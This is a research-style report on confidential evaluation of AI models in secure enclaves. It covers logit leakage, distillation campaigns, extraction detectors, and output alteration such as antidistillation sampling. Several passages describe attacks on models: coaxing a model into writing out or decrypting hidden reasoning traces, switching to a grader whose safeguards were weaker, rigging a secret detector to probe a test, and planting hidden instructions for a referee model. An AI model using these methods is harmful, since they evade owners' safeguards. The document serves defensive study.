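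Probabilities also carry information about the questions. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the log-probabilities of the answers. Using outputs from Llama 2 Chat, the second model recovered word for word 51% of prompts similar to its training data and 60% of a separate set of coding prompts. A model owner is well placed to train such a tool because it can run its own model on as many prompts as it likes.

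Reporting fewer logits does not entirely prevent leakage. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked models to say in one word whether a picture contained a certain object. From the two top logits, for "yes" and "no", they could predict mainly things that affected the answer, such as blur. With more of the top logits, they could also predict the object's size and material, which the question had not mentioned. This leakage matters only if the owner receives the logs or somebody publishes them.

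### Limiting the release

The safest arrangement is to compute the statistic inside the enclave and discard the logits. For a multiple-choice test, the code compares the four probabilities and releases one bit per question. For a calibration test, it can sort the answers into ten bands of confidence and report how many in each band were right. The evaluator has to choose its analysis in advance. If a result looks odd, it cannot inspect the numbers behind it, and has to write new code, get the owner's approval and use more of its output budget.

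The same applies to activations. A probe, a small classifier that looks for signs of, for example, deception in the hidden vectors, can run inside the enclave and release only its output. If the evaluator trained the probe on the model, the probe should stay in the enclave too, because a simple probe has one weight for each entry of the hidden vector, so the number of weights alone reveals h.

If the evaluator needs probabilities, the parties can agree on a short, fixed list of tokens, such as A, B, C and D. Counting independent directions in the logits reveals the model's width, h, only if the evaluator has logits for more than h tokens. Logits for four tokens have at most four independent directions, whatever the model's width. The list has to stay the same for the whole evaluation, because an evaluator that could change it and repeat the prompt would be able to collect values for the full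 vocabulary four tokens at a time.

Releasing the k most likely tokens is more flexible, because the evaluator doesn't have to name them in advance, but it is much safer when k is small. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that a ranking of the whole vocabulary, even without scores, is enough to reconstruct the last layer approximately, whereas a short ranking is not. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a small model's output distribution the top 20 tokens leave undetermined. The other tokens shared 17.6% of the probability on average. If only the relative scores of the top 20 were released, two models could match them exactly and still disagree about where up to 91% of the probability goes, on average. Releasing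 relative scores is therefore better for the owner than releasing the probabilities themselves.

An evaluator who sees only the top 20 tokens can miss rare events, because a model that starts a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts may do so with a token well outside that list. A short list also does little to prevent distillation, since a student model in the same experiments acquired 96% of the teacher's added mathematical skill from the teacher's written solutions alone.

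Any limit on tokens also requires a ban on adjustable logit biases. Even an interface that returns only text leaks logits if the user can set biases, because the user can find the smallest bias that makes the model choose a given token. Carlini and colleagues reduced this method to 3.7 queries per logit. Finding a width of 4,096 would still take about 62 million queries, so a limit of a few thousand questions would prevent it. Without biases, the evaluator cannot steer a model towards a required answer format. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing them with a list of forbidden tokens, which preserves some of that control.

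Rounding helps only if it reduces most of the listed probabilities to zero. Rounding to two decimal places does this, because at most 200 tokens can have the 0.5% probability needed to avoid rounding to zero. It also prevents the evaluator from measuring rare events, as a top-k limit does. Rounding log-probabilities to two decimal places does not help, because even very unlikely tokens keep distinct values.

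Random noise is a weaker defence. Khilar could still determine the toy model's width when the noise was as large as the logits, although the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise. Hasan and Vassilev found that both rounding and noise disrupted their attack on internal blocks, but spacing the measurements differently brought the average alignment back above 0.90. Noise strong enough to hide the weights would also obscure the small differences in probability that the evaluator requested logits to measure.

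## Training a copy on the evaluated model's answers

An evaluator who receives only plain text, with no logits or activations, can still use it for distillation, which means training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's answers. The student gains some of the teacher's ability without any of its weights. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation. In a confidential evaluation, the model's owner has agreed to a test but not to the training of a rival model, and the enclave cannot control what a recipient later does with the answers.

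### How a student learns from a teacher

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, documented every step of a small example. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and sent each one to a Google Gemini model that at the time displayed its reasoning trace, the text it writes before its final answer. They threw out failed and badly formatted responses, then every question that either of two open models could already answer. They picked 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 questions, covering 50 subjects and favouring long traces.

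They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on the new examples, adjusting its weights to make each next token of Gemini's text more probable. This took 26 minutes on 16 processors. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition for strong school students, the model's score rose from 8 correct answers to 15. Gemini answered 18 correctly.

In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an analysis by a developer of open models, says that customers of commercial services cannot do this because the services do not release enough information. An evaluator with full logits could do it, which is another reason to keep the logits in the enclave.

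The teacher can also grade the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A strong model can grade work that no simple program can check, such as a research plan. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used Anthropic's model Claude as a grader, giving it scoring rubrics to apply.

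Grades take up much less space than answers. Ten thousand scores from 1 to 10 fit in about four kilobytes, so an output budget would hardly restrict them. But the student's answers change as it learns, and the grader has to score the latest ones, so an evaluator would need to keep submitting new test items that contain them. If the evaluator has to fix all test items in advance, it gets only one round of grades, though it could still train its own grader on those.

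### Why reasoning traces teach more than answers

If the teacher's answer to a mathematics problem is just "204", the student can imitate the digits but learns nothing about how to reach them. A reasoning trace may contain thousands of tokens of intermediate steps, checks and abandoned attempts. In the s1 experiment, the grading model judged that only 53.6% of the chosen traces ended in a correct answer. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the incorrect ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

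*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports a test by Anthropic of student models trained on traces from Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on full traces solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A student trained on summaries of the traces solved 71.8%, which means it failed about 44% more tasks. Final answers alone would probably have taught less, because summaries still describe some of the reasoning.

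Companies have therefore stopped showing raw traces to customers. According to Interconnects, Google hid Gemini's soon after making them visible, probably because it feared distillation. Distillers respond by asking the model to include its reasoning in the visible answer. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. The Chinese technology company Alibaba added to each request a fixed instruction that made Claude write its reasoning between tags before answering.

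An evaluator could put the same instruction in its test items, so a rule that traces stay in the enclave is weak unless the parties also limit the length or format of the answers. An honest evaluator may have good reasons to want the traces, for example to check whether the model suspected it was being tested and changed its behaviour.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and the model's response, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Most of the requests concerned coding, multi-step tasks and the use of software tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger figures.

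| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | up to February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | up to February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | up to February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
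| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

Other published totals are lower because they predate the September figures. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* discusses Anthropic's June accusation, which attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures cannot be added. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington policy group SCSP, gives at least 44.8 million exchanges for four companies, but uses the June figure for Alibaba. SCSP also stresses that all these counts are allegations by the company that provided the service.

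The number of exchanges overstates the number of training examples. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up text it had already extracted. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the responses. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude. This trade matters for evaluations because even an evaluator that trains no models holds answers that somebody else might buy or steal.

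In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). They write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the data.

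A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had also trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

### How much distillation has mattered

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard development technique when US officials raised it in Chengdu in July 2026. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), another Reuters story, the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, describing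 it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Interconnects took a similar view of the February figures. It considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to noticeably affect a new model. The larger Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns would have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, compared with the 20 billion used to fine-tune the open model Olmo 3. On the same assumption, Alibaba's later campaign would have produced between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens.

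The analysis gives two reasons why even a large collection of answers may help less than expected. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made a student worse. The best models also depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, which uses most of its computing to generate the student's own attempts, and a teacher's text cannot replace those.

The timing gives some support to both sides. SCSP uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. On that index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by that November. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the campaigns the agencies describe, although earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed. In a later comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was five points behind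 Claude Fable 5. The agencies report that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of Fable 5's output.

SCSP acknowledges real engineering gains in China but warns that benchmark scores cannot distinguish them from the effects of distillation. Just Security concludes only that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. That is consistent with what the two people who spoke to Reuters said, and the public evidence does not justify the agencies' stronger claim. But the dispute is about whole product lines, while an owner deciding what to release needs to know how much a few thousand answers can improve an already good model.

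### What ten thousand answers can teach

An evaluation with 1,000 items, each sampled ten times to account for random variation, produces 10,000 exchanges. DeepSeek's campaign up to February, which Interconnects dismissed as small, was 15 times as large. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or 10,000 about every five minutes. If each answer has 2,000 tokens, the evaluation releases 20 million tokens, a thousandth of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data.

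Yet the s1 student model nearly doubled its competition score after training on 1,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues compared different selections from their data and listed the results of other student models of the same size.

| Training examples | Teacher | Student's score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26.7% |
| 1,000 chosen at random | Gemini | 36.7% |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | Gemini | 50.0% |
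| All 59,000 | Gemini | 53.3% |
| 17,000 (Sky-T1) | QwQ-32B-preview | 43.3% |
| 17,000 (Bespoke-32B) | DeepSeek R1 | 63.3% |
| 800,000 | DeepSeek R1 | 72.6% |

One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences mean little, and the difference between training on the 1,000 chosen examples and on the full 59,000 could easily be due to chance. The choice of examples clearly mattered. The teacher apparently mattered too, since R1's student did much better with the same number of examples. R1 itself scored 79.8% and QwQ 50.0%.

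Test designers also look for well-written, difficult and varied questions, so an evaluator's items may already be a good selection for training. The evaluator usually has an answer key too, so it can pick the best of ten attempts at each item. Ten attempts at one question are probably less useful for training than answers to ten different questions, but a recipient can also make more training examples from the answers it has. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them to make 10,750 bilingual training examples, AsiaOne reports.

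Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the 1,000 examples in s1 merely activated a reasoning ability that their student model had already absorbed from trillions of tokens of earlier training. Many open models released since then already write long reasoning traces, so a thousand more in ordinary mathematics would probably add much less today. Anthropic reports that its own distillation experiments significantly improved coding, reasoning and multi-step tasks with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. The smallest campaign in its September report had 400,000 exchanges, so this finding does not show what 10,000 could do.

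The answers are most useful to a distiller if the model is unreleased, because an evaluation might be a rival's only source of them. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. Collecting answers from released models is also becoming harder. Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%.

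### A narrow dangerous skill

A student model needs examples from many fields to catch up with a leading model in general. The questions in a test of dangerous capabilities all cover one field, such as chemistry or hacking, and 10,000 answers help the student catch up much more in a single field than across many.

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, measured this for chemical weapons. They collected 5,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet about making harmless organic chemicals, a total of 9.7 million tokens. They then used the answers to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that other developers had altered so that it never refused a request. The researchers tested the student on eight weapons-related tasks and calculated how much of its disadvantage it had made up:

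share of gap closed = (student after training − student before) / (teacher − student before)

The student closed about 39% of the gap to a version of Claude whose refusals the researchers had bypassed. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the student's own answers helped little or made the student worse, so the improvement came from the teacher's answers. Training on answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus about the same harmless chemicals closed 71% of the gap to the older Claude. The same number of answers therefore gives away more capability when the model is stronger.

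In a separate comparison, the results depended heavily on the subject of the answers. Answers on inorganic chemistry closed 11% of the gap, on biology 17%, and on making harmless organic chemicals 34%. Answers about chemical weapons closed 51%, even though the researchers had removed every example that mentioned a chemical from the eight tasks. To find out what a model could do if misused, an evaluator needs a version that does not refuse, and that version's answers would most resemble the chemical weapons answers, which closed the largest share of the gap.

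These percentages measure the quality of written instructions, which nobody tested in a laboratory. Another language model graded the instructions. It agreed with human experts on 88% of the answer pairs they compared, but caught only about half of the errors the researchers had planted. The student may therefore be less useful in practice than its score suggests.

Anthropic's findings differ on how much the subject of the collected exchanges matters. The company reports that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contain little about them, because general reasoning carries over, but it gives no figures. The two results could both be right if large collections of reasoning traces improve the distilled model's general reasoning, while a few thousand ordinary answers mostly improve its knowledge of the subject they cover.

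In hacking, the same questions can be used for distillation and evaluation. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu turned public lists of software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a prepared system. Evaluators commonly use this format to test a model's cyber abilities. Zhipu used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade solutions produced by another American company's leading model. It had first tried Claude Fable but gave up because that model's safeguards were stronger. A model's owner might switch such safeguards off for an evaluation of dangerous abilities.

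The chemistry experiment roughly indicates how strict an output budget would have to be. On some of the eight tasks, the student stopped improving after 500 examples, or about a million tokens at the average length. On three tasks, it was still improving at 10,000 examples. A budget meant to prevent this kind of training should therefore be well below a million tokens, whereas the evaluation with 10,000 answers releases 20 million. One way to stay within the budget is to grade the answers inside the enclave and release 50 of them for inspection, or about 100,000 tokens. These should be chosen at random, because an evaluator could pick the ones most useful for training.

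The budget for released answers, unlike the budget for the weights, must carry over even to a new model trained from scratch, because a student model can learn from the answers of both the old model and the new one. If ten evaluations of ten unrelated models each released 50 answers on the same hazard, the evaluator would have 500 training examples.

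## Detecting extraction without showing the queries to the model owner

Companies that sell access to a model try to detect distillation by looking for unusual patterns in their customers' queries. In a confidential evaluation, the owner is not allowed to see the queries, so a detector has to run inside the enclave. The detector's report to the owner is another release and counts against the test's output budget.

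### What detectors look for

PRADA, a detector that Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measured how far each new query to an image classifier lay from the nearest earlier one. For ordinary customers' images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers at the time made many of their queries by slightly altering earlier ones, which distorted the curve. An attacker with a large supply of natural images could avoid distorting it.

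Detectors for language models look for repetition across many accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, suggest distillation. The company also uses classifiers that recognise attempts to draw out reasoning, and it links accounts through shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Distillers try to hide the pattern, as when one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

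Some signs of extraction can be detected without reading any text. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise AI companies to watch for accounts whose usage is high for their subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and traffic on the scale of a large business. The agencies also want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to combine their observations, because distillers spread their requests across companies so that none sees the whole campaign.

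*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a newer method that diverts extraction programs to decoy topics. The system gives each query a suspicion score, which rises with the query's length, with words such as "define" and "explain", and with the number of queries in the session. Once the score passes a threshold, the system adds a mention of a decoy topic to each answer. The decoy topics are real but useless, such as an obsolete theory of disease. Many extraction programs base their next question on the previous answer, so they then use their queries on a network of 1,500 decoy topics, each linked to three others. In tests on GPT-4.1 in medicine, finance and law, this reduced the copy's agreement with the original by 6.2% on average. Splitting the queries among several sessions delays detection.

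Adding decoy phrases to the model's answers would be little use in a confidential evaluation. An evaluator with a fixed list of questions wouldn't follow them up, and they would change the answers being tested.

### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

Anthropic's latest defences concentrate on reasoning traces. The company's API returns each trace to the developer in encrypted form, and the developer's software sends it back with the next message so Claude has the full context. Distillers found they could edit the earlier conversation and get Claude to decrypt the trace and print it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check added to stop this. The API now returns an error unless each trace comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026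 on four other models. Honest developers who rewrite earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation, may have to change their software.

A two-stage classifier blocks requests for the reasoning in another form, such as a translation into another language. According to 许, the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Accounts that keep sending such requests face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. It says that turning away distillers, whose traffic amounted to trillions of tokens, has cost it meaningful revenue.

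*Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic bases this estimate of a 90 to 99% reduction on early evidence. The estimate covers reasoning traces, not ordinary answers, and it can't include campaigns that Anthropic has not noticed.

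OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports the same kind of attack, in which operators active since early July 2026 manipulated the company's models into reproducing protected reasoning without breaking any encryption. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate of one such attack fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

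Even so, distillers may not need the hidden traces. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, whereas a real distiller would then train the student with reinforcement learning. After that further training, data easily obtained from current APIs improved reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. They conclude that a defence probably fails if it releases enough information to reconstruct the traces approximately. Full written answers from an evaluation may well contain that much information.

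### Which signals remain in a confidential evaluation

Most of these methods assume that the owner can read the traffic on its own servers. In a confidential evaluation the owner cannot do this, but it also does not need some of the methods. It knows who the evaluator is, so it has no fake accounts to link, and both parties agree on the number of queries in advance. A program can check for edited conversations without showing anyone the text, so that check could run in the enclave.

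The remaining signals are in the wording of the questions and answers. An evaluation can hold back every answer until a detector inside the enclave has examined the complete set. A commercial service has to answer each customer promptly, so it may recognise a campaign only after thousands of answers have left. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, two hours was long enough for nearly 250,000 exchanges. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences that analyse whole batches could be more effective than existing ones.

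### Detectors that keep the queries sealed

In the simplest design, both parties approve a detector, the enclave runs it on all the questions and answers, and the owner receives one bit indicating whether it raised an alarm. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) proposes something similar for AI services in general. Safety classifiers in an enclave would check all requests and send anything they flagged to a second private system, which would decide how to respond. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil have already built enclave-based services that run models on private data, but the classifier layer and the extraction alarm are still proposals.

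The enclave could also report counts, such as the number of queries or the share that use the same template. Any API already counts queries, but the parties would need to round the figures. A query count rounded to the nearest thousand, up to 100,000, has 101 possible values and carries at most 6.7 bits about the test. A list of every item's exact length would reveal far more, and could be used to identify questions that the evaluator had taken from a public source. Gloria Z notes that the processor's performance counters are also risky, because researchers have shown that they can reveal secrets from inside an enclave. Counts that are safe to report still have limited value, since a large evaluation and a small distillation campaign can have the same totals.

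A language model could act as a referee and judge what the questions seem to be for. In the scheme that Shumailov and colleagues propose, the model might be allowed to reply only "evaluation" or "extraction". They show that models can already solve some simple cryptographic problems in this way, but consider the necessary guarantees only partly achievable today. Choosing the model is also difficult, because in practice enclaves can fully attest only models whose weights are public, and an evaluator could practise on a public model until its questions passed. The questions might also contain hidden instructions to the referee.

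A one-bit alarm carries no information about what triggered it, so someone may have to examine the evidence. The enclave could keep an encrypted log that a neutral party can open only after an alarm. Gloria Z suggests tamper-evident logs, but these would hold only summaries of each job. Logging the full text would require a neutral party whom the evaluator trusts with the whole test. Companies might agree on an auditing firm, but rival states would find it harder to agree on anyone, especially if the test contains information about weapons.

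Secure computation replaces the trusted hardware with cryptography. In multi-party computation, the owner could enter a secret detector and the evaluator its secret questions, and both would learn only whether the detector had flagged extraction. Existing protocols suit small, well-defined calculations, perhaps including a distance test like PRADA's, but Shumailov and colleagues consider them infeasible for complex judgements about unstructured text. Zero-knowledge proofs can show, without revealing the private data, that a particular model produced an answer, but Gloria Z writes that they slow the model down by several orders of magnitude. If the enclave works, the parties gain little from this extra computation.

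### A detector that asks about the test

Owners have good reason to keep their detectors secret, because distillers who knew the rules could avoid breaking them. But an owner can also use a secret detector to learn what is in the test. Suppose an owner wants to know whether a test of hacking skills covers a particular type of industrial controller. It supplies a detector that raises the alarm if any question mentions that controller and otherwise works normally. The owner receives only the single bit that the parties agreed on, but that bit is enough to reveal whether the test covers the controller. The owner can then train the model on that subject before the next evaluation.

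Reviewing the code may not reveal that the detector reacts to the controller. If the detector is a neural network, the owner can train this reaction into its weights, where an allow-list of functions can't catch it.

The safest remedy is for a third party to supply the detector and finalize it before the evaluation. If the owner insists on using its own detector, the evaluator can first test it on the questions in a separate enclave that sends any alarm only to the evaluator. If there is an alarm, the evaluator can withdraw before the owner learns anything. A hostile evaluator could also use these tests to reword its questions until they no longer triggered the detector, so the parties would have to limit the number of tests.

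Gloria Z describes a related safeguard for private AI services, in which a company publishes every software release in a public log so that it can't secretly give one user a modified version. An owner could similarly publish a fingerprint of its detector and use the same version with every evaluator. The owner could still hide a question in that version, but couldn't secretly change the question for each run.

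### False alarms

An honest evaluation has many of the features that detectors look for. Its questions often share a template and concentrate on one subject, they may require step-by-step reasoning, and each may be repeated ten times. Dai and Dong's published settings would flag almost any long test. With their detector set for 1,000 queries, an evaluation in a single session would cross the threshold by its 358th question, whatever the subject, if the questions were at least eight tokens long.

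Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if hostile evaluations are rare. Suppose that 1 run in 100 is hostile, and that the detector correctly classifies 95% of hostile runs and 95% of honest runs. The results for 10,000 runs would be as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile runs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

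Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are true. This proportion depends heavily on how common hostile runs are. If 1 run in 1,000 is hostile, fewer than 2% of alarms are true. The figure rises to 83% if 1 run in 5 is hostile, which may be more realistic between rival states.

If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest runs and still caught 95% of hostile ones, about 91% of alarms in the original example would be correct. Anthropic's classifier has a false alarm rate that low, but on commercial traffic, most of which probably looks much less like distillation than an evaluation does. False alarms also accumulate over a long test if each request is judged separately. If each of 1,000 honest questions had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false flag would be 63%. The alarm should therefore depend on the whole set of questions.

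A detector would miss some hostile evaluations, because the evaluator can ask the same questions an honest one would and later train a student model on the answers. An output budget still limits the damage in this case.

The parties also need to agree in advance on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm cancels the evaluation, an owner who expects a bad result benefits from an oversensitive detector. It would be better to hold back only the full answers until a neutral party has reviewed them. The enclave could still release the overall score or the verdict, which is almost useless for training a copy.

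## Altering outputs to spoil distillation but not the evaluation

A detector can miss an evaluator who later trains a student model on the answers, so the model owner may want to alter the answers before they leave the enclave, keeping them correct but making them poor training material. In an advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend something similar for commercial services: US companies should subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make distillation less useful. The agencies also warn that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures.

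Most published methods change the reasoning trace and try to preserve the final answer.

### How antidistillation sampling works

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known method in *Antidistillation Sampling*. A model normally picks each token at random, with chances that depend on its own probabilities:

chance of a token ∝ exp( log p(token) / τ )

Here p is the teacher's probability for the token and τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the chances equal the teacher's probabilities, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Antidistillation sampling adds a second term:

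chance of a token ∝ exp( log p(token) / τ + λ × Δ(token) )

Δ estimates how much worse a student would get from training on that token, and λ sets how strongly this estimate influences the choice. In the following invented example, with τ = 1, the teacher's second most likely token becomes the most likely.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Δ | Chance at λ = 1 | Chance at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
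| "so" | 60% | −0.4 | 38% | 20% |
| "then" | 30% | +0.6 | 52% | 73% |
| "hence" | 10% | 0 | 10% | 7% |

The owner does not know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small open model as a stand-in, called the proxy student. Ideally, it would train the proxy on one token and measure the change in the proxy's error on a set of reasoning problems:

Δ(token) = ℓ(θ + η∇log p(token)) − ℓ(θ)

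In this formula, θ is the proxy's weights, ℓ is its error, p is its probability for the token, and η is the training step size. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient ∇log p(token) makes the token more probable. Calculating Δ this way would take a training step and a full test for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher generates a token.

Savani and colleagues avoid this with a piece of calculus. For a very small step, the change in error is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, ∇ℓ(θ) and ∇log p(token). The same inner product also measures how fast the token's log-probability rises when the proxy's weights move in the direction that increases its error. The owner can therefore calculate the gradient g = ∇ℓ(θ) once, save a second copy of the proxy with its weights shifted slightly along g, and compare the two copies:

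Δ(token) ≈ [ log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ) ] / ε

The shifted copy is slightly worse at the reasoning problems. If it gives a token a higher probability than the original proxy does, training on that token would probably make a student worse too. Running each copy once gives an estimate of this effect for every token in the vocabulary.

### The cost in accuracy

Savani and colleagues used an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. Raising λ makes the traces less useful for training but also makes the teacher less accurate. The teacher could still score 70% when its traces left the student scoring lower than before distillation. Raising the temperature had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's score had dropped to 20%. The method does not seem to require a good guess about the distiller's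 model, because the proxy and the student came from different model families.

The owner gains nothing by lowering the student's score further, since a distiller who sees that the data did harm can discard it and keep the original student. The teacher's score of 70% is also a considerable loss. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) later reported that the same teacher scored about 89% with unaltered outputs on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics exercises.

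In the published examples, the teacher's traces became less readable at settings that lowered its accuracy. At 82% accuracy, its trace for a problem about saving money was readable, apart from a slip that it corrected at once. At 71%, a trace about a painter's income repeated the word "fiber" and included a statement that the model was not designed to help with sales calculations, but then gave the correct answer of 1,200 dollars. At 28%, much of the trace was gibberish in a mixture of English and Chinese, though the final answer was still correct.

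### Rewriting, deleting and adapting

Three methods published in 2026 try to keep the text readable. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, by Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), lets the teacher finish its answer and then has a second model rewrite the reasoning. The most effective instruction, which a language model found by trial and error, was to write dense, formal technical prose. On GSM8K, a student scored 57.7% after training on the original traces and 8.6% after training on the rewritten ones. For harder problems, a language model rated the quality of the rewritten traces 3.83 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for the originals and 2.71 for traces from antidistillation sampling.

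The teacher's score rose from 88.8% to 91.6%, because the rewriting model had 120 billion parameters and corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. When the rewriting model was no larger than the teacher, the teacher's score hardly changed, at 88.1%, but the student reached 30.2%. Ma and colleagues trained another student on the final answers alone, and it scored 5.2%, so withholding the reasoning protected the teacher slightly better than rewriting it.

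*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that distillers can recognise spoiled traces and filter them out. It reports that, on average, about 59% of a trace from antidistillation sampling had no meaningful content. Its own method, TARS, deletes whole sentences from finished traces. TARS targets sentences that strongly influence the later reasoning, beginning with those that express doubt, make plans or check earlier steps. It leaves the final answer in place, so at every setting the teacher scores 88.9% on GSM8K and 54.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The student's accuracy fell further as TARS deleted more sentences.

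The deletions are hard to notice only if there are few of them. A judging model rated the original MATH traces 4.62 out of 5, and the rating fell to 4.34 after five deletions and 2.56 after thirty. GSM8K solutions are shorter, and thirty deletions reduced their rating from 4.89 to 1.06.

Dao and colleagues add a small network, called a logit adapter, that adjusts the scores the teacher gives each possible next token. The owner trains the adapter in advance, using a proxy student to find where imitation is most fragile. Other parts of the training keep the output close to the teacher's likely choices so that the text stays fluent. The adapter is fast because it does not need the proxy after training. A batch of answers took 31.5 seconds, compared with 25.8 for the unaltered teacher and 89.2 for antidistillation sampling.

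The table shows average results on GSM8K over three runs. The student scored 43.5% before distillation. A language model graded the fluency of the traces from 1 to 100.

| Method | Teacher's score | Student's score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 89.4% | 57.5% | 97 |
| Antidistillation sampling, weak | 89.2% | 60.5% | 96 |
| Adapter, weak | 89.4% | 56.1% | 98 |
| Antidistillation sampling, medium | 79.1% | 50.8% | 65 |
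| Adapter, medium | 79.9% | 47.7% | 88 |
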